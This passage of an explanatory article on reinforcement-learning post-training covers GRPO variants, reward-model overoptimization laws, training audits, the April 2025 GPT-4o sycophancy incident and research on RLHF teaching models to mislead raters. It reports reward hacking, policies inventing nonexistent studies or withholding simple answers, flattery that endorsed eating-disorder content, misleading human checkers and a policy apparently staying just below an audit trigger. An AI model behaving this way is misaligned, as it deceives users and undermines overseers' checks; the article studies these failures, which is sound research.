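|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces programming rating | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| Following exact instructions, IF-Eval (%) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, AI-judged win rate (%) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
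| Arena-Hard, AI-judged (%) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Training with rewards from automatic checks improved reasoning but hardly changed the scores from AI judges. The final stage raised the scores on both AI-judged tests and the programming rating, but hardly changed the AIME score. Some of the gain on Arena-Hard may come from the reward model, which was trained on pairs that DeepSeek-V3 had judged using Arena-Hard's own prompt format.

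The whole process took 147,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about \$294,000 at \$2 an hour. That figure does not include training the base model.

### Length bias and Dr. GRPO

R1-Zero's responses may also have grown longer because of a bias in GRPO, which divides each response's contribution by its length. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, each token of a 100-token answer gets a penalty of 0.01, but each token of a 1,000-token answer gets only 0.001. Training therefore discourages short wrong answers more strongly than long ones. It also reinforces short correct answers more strongly than long ones.

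*RL in Name Only* (2025) found evidence that wrong answers cause much of the lengthening. A simpler fine-tuning method with the same flaw produced longer outputs when trained on both correct and incorrect responses than when trained only on correct ones.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposed a corrected version called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"). It divides every response's loss by the same constant, such as the maximum length, and uses $r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)$ as the advantage. In tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, responses at first grew longer under both methods as the reward rose. They kept growing under GRPO after the improvement had slowed, but levelled off under Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO also produced much shorter wrong answers, with no loss of accuracy.

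The same paper found that all five open-source PPO implementations it examined also divided the loss by response length, although PPO's formula doesn't. Several teams had used such code to reproduce the growth in R1-Zero's response length, so their results are weak evidence that better reasoning caused the growth.

### Dividing by the spread

Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation. This division gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. In a group of 16 answers marked right or wrong, a single correct answer has a GRPO advantage of 3.87, while each correct answer in an evenly split group has an advantage of 1. Without the division, these advantages are 0.94 and 0.5.

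This overstates the bias, because the other 15 answers in the lopsided group have much smaller advantages than the lone correct one. The absolute values of all 16 advantages in that group add up to 48 percent of the even group's total under GRPO and 23 percent under Dr. GRPO. In a simulation with 6,000 questions, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) found that questions with solve rates below 10 or above 90 percent received 17.0 percent of the total update under GRPO and 14.3 percent under Dr. GRPO.

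The extra weight may not be a fault. A developer may well want to concentrate on hard questions, and in the same simulation GRPO raised the solve rate on the hardest quarter of the questions to 99 percent. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends Dr. GRPO when the easiest prompts dominate the updates, or when responses get longer without becoming more accurate.

Neither version learns anything from a group whose answers are all right or all wrong, because every advantage is then zero. DAPO, another variant, discards such groups and samples answers to new questions instead.

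### Token-level ratios, GSPO and CISPO

A third problem concerns the probability ratios, which correct for using responses from an older version of the policy. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that GRPO applies this correction at the wrong level. The reward belongs to the whole response, but each token gets its own ratio, based on a single sample. These ratios add noise that builds up over long responses. The team saw training collapse and couldn't recover it by returning to an earlier version of the model and changing the settings.

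Their method, GSPO, uses one ratio for the whole response:

$$s_i = \left( \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)} \right)^{1/L_i}$$

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. It replaces $\rho_{i,t}$ in the clipped objective, so every token in a response has the same weight, and clipping keeps or drops the response as a whole. The clipping limits are much tighter than GRPO's: 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above. A 1,000-token response with a positive advantage reaches the upper limit when its total probability has risen by about 49 percent.

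The problem is especially serious in *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their subnetworks, called experts, for each token. In a 48-layer Qwen model, about 10 percent of the experts chosen for a given response changed after a single update, which made the token ratios change sharply. GRPO needed a workaround that reused the earlier choice of experts, but GSPO trained stably without it and reached higher accuracy with the same amount of computation. Alibaba used GSPO for its Qwen3 models.

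GSPO's results are more convincing than the theory behind them. An exact correction for a whole response would use the full ratio rather than its root, and GSPO also computes each ratio from a single sample. The method may work mainly because the root keeps the ratios in a manageable range.

MiniMax, another Chinese company, kept the token ratios but changed what clipping does. With PPO or GRPO, a token that passes the limit stops contributing to the update. This particularly affects rare words such as "wait" or "however", which can double in probability after one step and often mark the point where a model reconsiders. MiniMax's CISPO (2025) limits the token's weight but keeps its gradient:

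$$\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\epsilon_{\text{low}},\, 1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})\; \hat A_i\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

CISPO treats the clipped ratio as a constant during training. If a token has a positive advantage and a ratio of 2, and the upper limit is 1.2, GRPO's clipped objective gives the token no gradient, while CISPO gives it a gradient with a weight of 1.2.

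### What preference training still does

Automatic checks need a right answer, which many chatbot requests don't have. Guo and colleagues consider it an open problem to apply reinforcement learning to tasks such as writing, because a learned reward becomes easier to exploit the longer training continues. The training recipes of 2026 still use learned judgements for helpfulness, tone and style. GLM-5, for example, was trained first on reasoning, then on agentic tasks, and last on general requests, where reward models supplied part of the reward. But the judgements now take a different form, and people supply fewer of them directly.

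A *generative reward model* writes out an assessment before giving its verdict, whereas a standard reward model only returns a number. DeepSeek-V3 served as a generative reward model in two parts of R1's training. To judge helpfulness, it wrote its own answer to the prompt, then looked for mistakes in two responses and chose one of five verdicts, ranging from the first response being "significantly better" to the second being "significantly better". For some reasoning problems that simple rules couldn't mark, it compared the model's answer with a reference answer, explained its analysis and ended with "correct" or "incorrect". Developers can read these explanations when a verdict looks wrong. But writing them takes far more computation than producing one score, and the policy can still learn to exploit the reward model's biases.

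*Rubrics* break the judgement into smaller questions. A developer attaches a list of criteria to each prompt, and a language model checks which ones a response meets. If criterion $j$ has weight $w_j$, and $c_j$ is 1 when the response meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward can be

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

For a question about taking ibuprofen with a blood thinner, a rubric might give 5 points for mentioning the risk of bleeding, 3 for suggesting a call to a pharmacist and 2 for plain language. A response that meets every criterion except suggesting the call gets 7 of the 10 points, or a score of 0.7. Experts can supply their judgement before training by writing the criteria or correcting a model's draft of them, instead of making thousands of comparisons. But a rubric covers only what people can write down, so comparisons remain useful for other qualities, such as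 whether a story is good.

*On-policy distillation* passes on preferences that another model has already learned. This is how the specialist recipes of 2026 merge their specialists into one final model. Training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{specialist}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

If the final model gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the specialist gives it 0.1, the token receives a signal of $\log(0.1/0.4)$, or −1.39. Every token gets such a signal, whereas a reward model gives one score for the whole response.

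This step needs no reward model or new comparisons, but it is closely related to RLHF. If a specialist had reached the optimal policy for the KL-penalized objective, a final model that matched it would maximize the same objective. The final model would also inherit any mistakes in the specialist's reward model.

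## Experiments on how far a reward model can be optimized

Stiennon and colleagues found that optimizing against a reward model improves summaries up to a point and then makes them worse. Measuring summary quality at each level of optimization required new human ratings, so mapping the relationship in detail would have been very expensive.

### A large reward model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judgments with the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they treated as the true reward, or *gold reward*. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the response in each pair with the higher gold reward. They held back a tenth of the pairs and used the rest to train smaller *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against each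 proxy with PPO or best-of-n, and could easily measure the gold reward of any result.

This design isolates the error from learning a judge's preferences with a limited model and limited data. It can't show whether the judge is right. If a trick like the robot hand's fake grasp fools the raters, a gold model trained on their choices will reward it too. The labels were also perfectly consistent, unlike those of human raters. Gao and colleagues add that reward models may resemble one another too closely for the results to carry over to people. The human ratings of summaries suggest that the general shape carries over, but the exact numbers may not.

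### Two laws and their peaks

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one, and set the starting policy's gold reward to 0. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gold reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the measurements, separately for each method. This $\beta$ is not the KL coefficient. Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how fast the gold reward rises at first, and $\beta$ how strongly errors in the proxy pull it back down. The peak is where the derivative is zero:

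| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative | $\alpha - 2\beta d$ | $\alpha - \beta - \beta \log d$ |
| Peak at $d =$ | $\alpha / (2\beta)$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Gold reward at the peak | $\alpha^2 / (4\beta)$ | $\beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Back to 0 at $d =$ | $\alpha / \beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

With best-of-n, the whole gain is gone when the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak. With reinforcement learning, this happens at $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the value at the peak.

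The exponential makes the reinforcement-learning peak sensitive to $\beta$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the peak is at 7.4 nats, where the gold reward is 1.36. If $\beta$ falls to 0.4, the peak moves to 20 nats and the gold reward there rises to 1.79.

Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying several, rather than deriving them from a theory. They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to $n = 1{,}000$, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right at the start, where its slope is infinite. Neither formula fitted the proxy's own scores well.

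### What moves the peak

Larger reward models were harder to overoptimize. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ stayed about the same at every size while $\beta$ fell smoothly, so the peak was higher and came after more optimization.

More data also helped, but less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as much data helped substantially, but four passes over the same data gave no higher gold reward than one pass.

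Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes and found that size had little effect on overoptimization. The policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than the one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same.

The KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but not the gold reward, which depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty therefore acted like early stopping, making the policy settle at an earlier point on the same curve. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings, and they ran their other experiments without a penalty.

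KL divergence is also a poor way to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-n. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence for the same gain, partly because a policy can drift in ways that affect neither the proxy reward nor the gold reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold reward.

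### Noise alone cannot explain the fall

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Gao and colleagues use a classification of its causes by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. The simplest, *regressional* Goodhart, is the effect that makes the top scorer in an exam do slightly worse on a resit. Suppose the proxy reward is $\hat X = X + Z$, where $X$ is the gold reward, $Z$ is independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with a mean of zero. The average gold reward of responses with a given proxy reward is then

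$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}\, \hat X$$

If the gold reward has a variance of 4 and the noise a variance of 1, responses with a proxy reward of 5 have an average gold reward of 4. The remaining fifth of the proxy reward is noise. This kind of noise can make the average gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy reward, but it can't make it fall as the proxy reward rises.

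Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to *extremal* Goodhart, in which a pattern in the training data doesn't hold outside it. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping. In *causal* Goodhart, the policy optimizes a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. For example, informative answers may tend to be long, but making an answer longer doesn't make it informative. This kind would look more like noise in these experiments. In *adversarial* Goodhart, the policy manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that the laws may not hold for stronger models.

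### The same curve without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its policies deteriorate in a similar way. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes on the Reddit summaries with DPO, IPO and SLiC, a variant with a different loss function. In place of the gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to the human-written ones. They tried seven strengths of the KL constraint for each method.

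Win rates rose and then fell as the divergence grew. With the loosest constraints, models often did best after only a quarter of a pass through the data. IPO was less prone to overoptimization than DPO. The 1-billion-parameter model began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion one was more resistant. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' result on policy size, because a larger policy in DPO is also a larger implicit reward model.

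The reinforcement-learning law fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning law. The data therefore confirm the hump but don't settle which formula describes it. Correcting for length changed the curve but didn't remove the hump.

### How much more data can buy

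Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified problem. They assume that the gold rewards of possible responses are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The policy can diverge by at most $K$ nats and learns from $M$ comparisons that the developer chooses without knowing the rewards.

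Raising the average of a normal distribution by $g$ standard deviations requires a KL divergence of at least $g^2/2$ nats from the original distribution. A limit of $K$ nats therefore allows an increase of at most $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations, which is four when $K = 8$.

The data impose another. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, and nothing is known about the rest. At best, the policy can find the top response among those $2M$. The best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution is typically about $\sqrt{2 \log N}$ standard deviations above the average. If only a fraction $p$ of responses are relevant to a given prompt, the full bound is

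$$\text{gain} \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to this limit. They pick about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compare every pair, which gives the full ranking of those responses. Because the logarithm of a square root is half the original logarithm, this falls short of the limit by a factor of at most about $\sqrt 2$ when both quantities are large. The same law holds when the comparisons are noisy.

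It follows that the useful budget grows only with the logarithm of the data. If the attainable gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million multiplies it by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log 1{,}000{,}000}{\log 10{,}000}} = \sqrt{1.5} \approx 1.22$$

The returns from more data thus diminish quickly. A hundredfold increase raises the bound by only about 22 percent if $p$ is left out, and by 58 percent if only one response in a thousand is relevant to a given prompt. The gain is larger in the second case because the smaller dataset contains so few relevant responses.

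To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached for any $n$ up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 percent of the variation across dataset sizes, compared with 80.3 percent for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1 percent for $M$. But $\log M$ explained 99.0 percent, and there was a statistical reason to prefer $\sqrt{\log M}$ only for the larger proxies.

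The experiment used no human raters and trained no policies. It also chose the best $n$ by looking at the gold reward, which a developer can't do.

In the theory, the gain levels off at the ceiling but never falls, because the ideal proxy gives every response its expected gold reward. A response that nobody has compared therefore gets an average score. Real reward models can score such responses too highly, and most remedies are designed to correct this.

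### Collecting labels where the policy is going

The oldest remedy is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues used their law to estimate its effect. If training covers a distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model each time and the same constants throughout, the final gold reward is

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

The peak is then $k$ times as far out and $k$ times as high. This is implausible for large $k$, and Gao and colleagues say that the formula must fail beyond some number of rounds. In practice, the benefit shrinks from round to round, according to work by Lorenz Wolf and colleagues cited in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026).

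In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) aim for a similar benefit from a single round of labels. In their method, *envelope sampling*, they consider every reward function close to the current judge's scores. For each possible output, they find the highest probability it could have after optimizing any one of these functions, then sample outputs for labelling in proportion to that probability. One way to do this is to train a policy against the uncorrected judge, draw outputs from the policy, and keep the rarer ones more often.

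In the main experiment, a small model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and a second model judged how complete the notes were. The judge rewarded vital signs, including ones the small model had made up. A third model labelled eight notes, a fourth used those labels to rewrite the judge's criteria, and the small model was then trained against the corrected judge.

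| | Before training | Labels on ordinary notes | Labels from envelope sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with three or more invented vital signs | 1.6% | 19.8% | 1.0% |
| Quality according to the reference model | 0.651 | 0.563 | 0.658 |

Ordinary notes rarely contained the error, so labelling eight of them seldom exposed it. Envelope sampling prevented the damage, but quality was barely higher than before training. The experiment used GPT-5.6 Terra as the reference instead of a physician. The theory also assumes that the judge is already close to the truth.

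### Ensembles and pessimistic estimates

A developer can also train several reward models and distrust responses on which they disagree. Pessimistic methods score each response near the bottom of its plausible range. Aouad and colleagues cite a proof by Banghua Zhu and colleagues that, if the data cover good responses, a policy trained on the most likely reward model can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds.

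Ensembles are only a partial solution, because models that share the same pretraining tend to make the same mistakes. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". In Wang and colleagues' experiments, using the lower of two reward models' scores as the reward did worse than no remedy, even though the models came from different families. That test used only two reward models and two training runs, so it isn't strong evidence against larger ensembles.

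### Auditing the policy during training

Wang and colleagues treat overoptimization as an economic problem, in which a firm (the policy) earns money from a regulator (the reward model) without providing anything of value. Using policies with 1 to 2 billion parameters, they found that 41 to 66 percent of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward. The gold reward levelled off but didn't collapse, which they attribute to the KL penalty.

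Each policy learned whatever its reward model overrated. One reward model overrated confident detail, and its policies described nonexistent studies, laws and companies as if they were real in 97 to 100 percent of tests, up from 83 to 95 percent before this training. The other overrated displays of diligence, and its policies left 67 to 98 percent of simple factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead.

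In the audits, a random share of responses received the gold reward instead of the proxy reward, minus a fine if the proxy reward had been far too high. Wang and colleagues held constant the product of the fine and the chance of an audit. AI judges then compared the trained policy's responses with those of the supervised model it started from.

| Condition | Share of responses audited | Win rate |
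|---|---|---|
| No audit | 0 | 66.6% |
| Rare audits, heavy fines | 2% | 67.2% |
| Occasional audits, medium fines | 5% | 70.8% |
| Occasional audits, no fines | 5% | 68.0% |
| Frequent audits, light fines | 20% | 71.4% |
| Audits where two reward models disagree | about 8% | 73.1% |
| Length penalty | 0 | 60.4% |
| Lower of two reward models' scores | 0 | 61.4% |

Frequent light fines worked better than rare heavy ones, partly because a few enormous fines made the training updates erratic. But frequent fines required more audits. A run generated about 307,000 responses, so auditing 20 percent of them meant checking about 61,000, compared with 6,000 at 2 percent. Auditing 5 percent gave most of the benefit. The audits were cheap here because two larger reward models supplied the gold reward, but checks by experts would cost far more. Targeted audits had the highest win rate, though there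 was a slight sign that the policy learned to keep disagreement just below the level that triggered them.

### Whether benchmark accuracy predicts the result

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests how well this works. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts, and on most of them a reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with performance in best-of-16 sampling.

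The benchmark was much less useful for PPO. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 of the reward models. Very weak ones gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 worked about equally well. Some of the highest-scoring reward models helped little because they were built on a different base model from the policy's. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a top reward model instead of using the model itself.

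Wang and colleagues, however, found that reward models gave slightly higher scores to policies from their own family, but the share of empty gains was about the same as for other families. All of the reward models had trained on responses from every family, so familiarity with a policy's writing style may matter more than shared ancestry.

A benchmark can also miss rare errors that optimization exploits. Suppose one response in a thousand uses a trick that the reward model scores above everything else. The trick appears in only about 0.2 percent of random pairs, so it hardly affects accuracy. Best-of-16 picks a response with the trick 1.6 percent of the time, and best-of-1,000 does so 63 percent of the time. PPO can learn to use it in every response. This may partly explain why benchmark scores predict best-of-16 results so much better than PPO results.

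*R-Align* (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with two reward models that had similar scores on standard benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on tests of its abilities while the other collapsed. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) likewise found that a reward model with a higher benchmark score didn't necessarily produce a better policy. It also found that a 7-billion-parameter reward model encouraged longer answers, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length stable.

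Higher accuracy can even accompany worse training results. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges of short stories to agree with a 32-billion-parameter gold judge. Judges that wrote out their reasoning agreed with the gold judge more often than those that gave only a verdict, but in seven of eight settings the verdict-only judges trained policies that the gold judge rated higher. A reasoning judge with 79.2 percent accuracy also gave better training results than a later version of the same judge with 82.3 percent.

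This reversal may be partly due to the gold judge, which also gave only verdicts. A different judge preferred the stories from the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is close to chance. High ratings also didn't guarantee variety. In one setting, 94 percent of the stories from the policy's best-rated checkpoint had the same opening line.

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, show mathematically what an average measure of agreement leaves out. Close to the starting policy, the exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective changes human-rated quality by approximately

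$$A d + B d^2, \qquad A = \sqrt 2\, \rho\, \sigma_J$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the proxy and human ratings and $\sigma_J$ is the standard deviation of those ratings. This has the same form as Gao and colleagues' best-of-n law. With a perfect correlation, the first term equals Aouad and colleagues' limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The correlation doesn't determine $B$, which depends on how good the responses at the extremes of the proxy's range are. Two reward models can therefore agree with people equally well on average and still produce different gains.

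Choi and colleagues estimate both numbers before any optimization, from items that several people have rated. On ratings of summaries, their forecast for a divergence of 0.10 nats had an average error of 0.017, compared with 0.031 when they left out $B$. They tested the forecast only up to 0.10 nats, and even best-of-2 usually reaches about 0.19 nats.

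## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and flattery learned from user ratings

The overoptimization experiments treated the gold reward as correct by definition. A company that trains on its users' approval can't treat that approval as correct, because people may like an answer that is false or bad for them. OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, a model it had offered in ChatGPT since May 2024.

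The updated model flattered people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them. Researchers call this behaviour *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or praising users when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests.

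OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the model's behaviour had led OpenAI to change the system prompt, the instructions that precede every conversation. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### What changed and which checks missed it

The update combined several training changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI already used several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

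| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests on fixed datasets | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the model was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| Safety tests that could block a release | Mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users |
| Test for sycophancy | None |

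The user trial was unlikely to expose the problem because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of approval that training had rewarded. OpenAI released the update despite the experts' unease and later called the decision "the wrong call".

OpenAI is less certain about the cause than about what it changed and which tests it ran. Its "early assessment" was that the changes may have combined to make the model more sycophantic. It believes that they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

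In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from a few days earlier, OpenAI blames too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither statement reports the most direct test, retraining the model without the new signal. Neither gives the signal's weight or explains how OpenAI turned clicks into a reward.

### How a slight preference grows

Optimization can turn a slight preference into a much larger one, as in the earlier arithmetic about raters under strain. This could happen even when the main reward favors the opposite behavior. Suppose, for example, that a user states a mistaken belief, and the main reward scores a correction 0.3 points above agreement. Users prefer agreement 55% of the time, so a reward model trained on their choices scores agreement 0.2 points above a correction. The reference policy agrees half the time, $\beta$ is 0.1, and training reaches the exact optimum of the KL-penalized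 objective.

| Weight on users' ratings | Combined score of agreement minus correction | How often the trained policy agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.30 | 5% |
| 0.5 | −0.05 | 38% |
| 0.7 | +0.05 | 62% |
| 1 | +0.20 | 88% |

At equal weights, the combined reward still favours the correction, but the policy agrees eight times as often as it would without the ratings.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the general rule. For a prompt that contains a false belief, let $p$ be the probability that the reference policy agrees. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over its agreeing responses and $m_0$ the average over its corrections. At the optimum, the probability of agreement changes by

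$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is small when a policy is already sure of the facts and rarely agrees, so training changes that policy less. If the policy in the last row had started at 1 percent agreement, it would have ended at 7 percent instead of 88. Weak optimization shifts the policy toward whichever kind of response has the higher average reward, but under strong optimization a few agreeing responses with very high scores can increase agreement even if the average reward for agreeing is lower.

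This effect doesn't always occur when raters prefer agreement most of the time. Suppose one correction in ten is excellent, and raters prefer it to an agreeing response 99 times in 100, but they prefer agreement to the other corrections 60 percent of the time. Raters then choose agreement 54 percent of the time overall, but the average correction still scores about 0.1 points higher than an agreeing response.

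Shapira and colleagues also tested real reward models, using factual questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed the model's first answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. Best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

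### What preference data reward

Researchers suspected that human feedback caused sycophancy well before the GPT-4o incident. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, and a logistic regression predicted the raters' choices from those labels. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors. Raters were also more likely to choose truthful responses, and no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

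They then tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception higher than a bare correction 95 percent of the time. When the correction explained the mistake, it usually scored higher than the false reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the false reply still scored higher 45 percent of the time. The test was deliberately severe, because each false reply was the one that another Anthropic reward model rated best out of 4,096 samples. The 95 percent figure probably also reflects the reward model's tendency to score detailed replies higher, since the bare corrections lacked detail.

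Optimizing against this reward model had mixed effects. For example, assistants repeated a user's mistake about who had written a poem more often as Claude 2's reinforcement learning progressed, but less often with best-of-n sampling from a different model.

More recent measurements also find a modest preference for agreeable responses. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. The preferred responses contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) note that agreement is often right, and had an AI judge assess users' claims as well as the responses. They report figures for three datasets, including Community Alignment, which has raters in five countries.

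| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Preferred response less agreeable | Gap in points | Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Many of the positive gaps came from cases where the user was right. A reward model could still learn from those cases to give higher scores to agreement in general.

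Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) dispute that preference training is the main cause of sycophancy in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They ran three sycophancy benchmarks on three open models after each stage of training. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, every model already scored at least 92 percent of what it would score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

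This is good evidence that sycophancy can start early, but it doesn't rule out user ratings as a cause of the GPT-4o incident. The three models had at most 8 billion parameters, and their preference training used DPO or a related method instead of reinforcement learning on clicks. Some of their supervised examples also came from larger models that had gone through preference training, so preferences may have influenced the smaller models that way.

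### Answers that raters cannot check

Errors that raters can't detect are a harder problem than flattery, which a user may at least recognize. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF. In one task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was correct, with the model arguing for one of them. In the other, 10 students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. Participants earned more money for correct judgements.

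| Task and training reward | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, passing the two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 points after training, although the models' accuracy barely improved. The trained reading models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests raters tended to try.

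However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, report major bugs in the code that they say made the training unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. The raters' errors were real and show that people can be easy to mislead when time is short. But they are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, at least until someone repeats the other experiments with corrected code.

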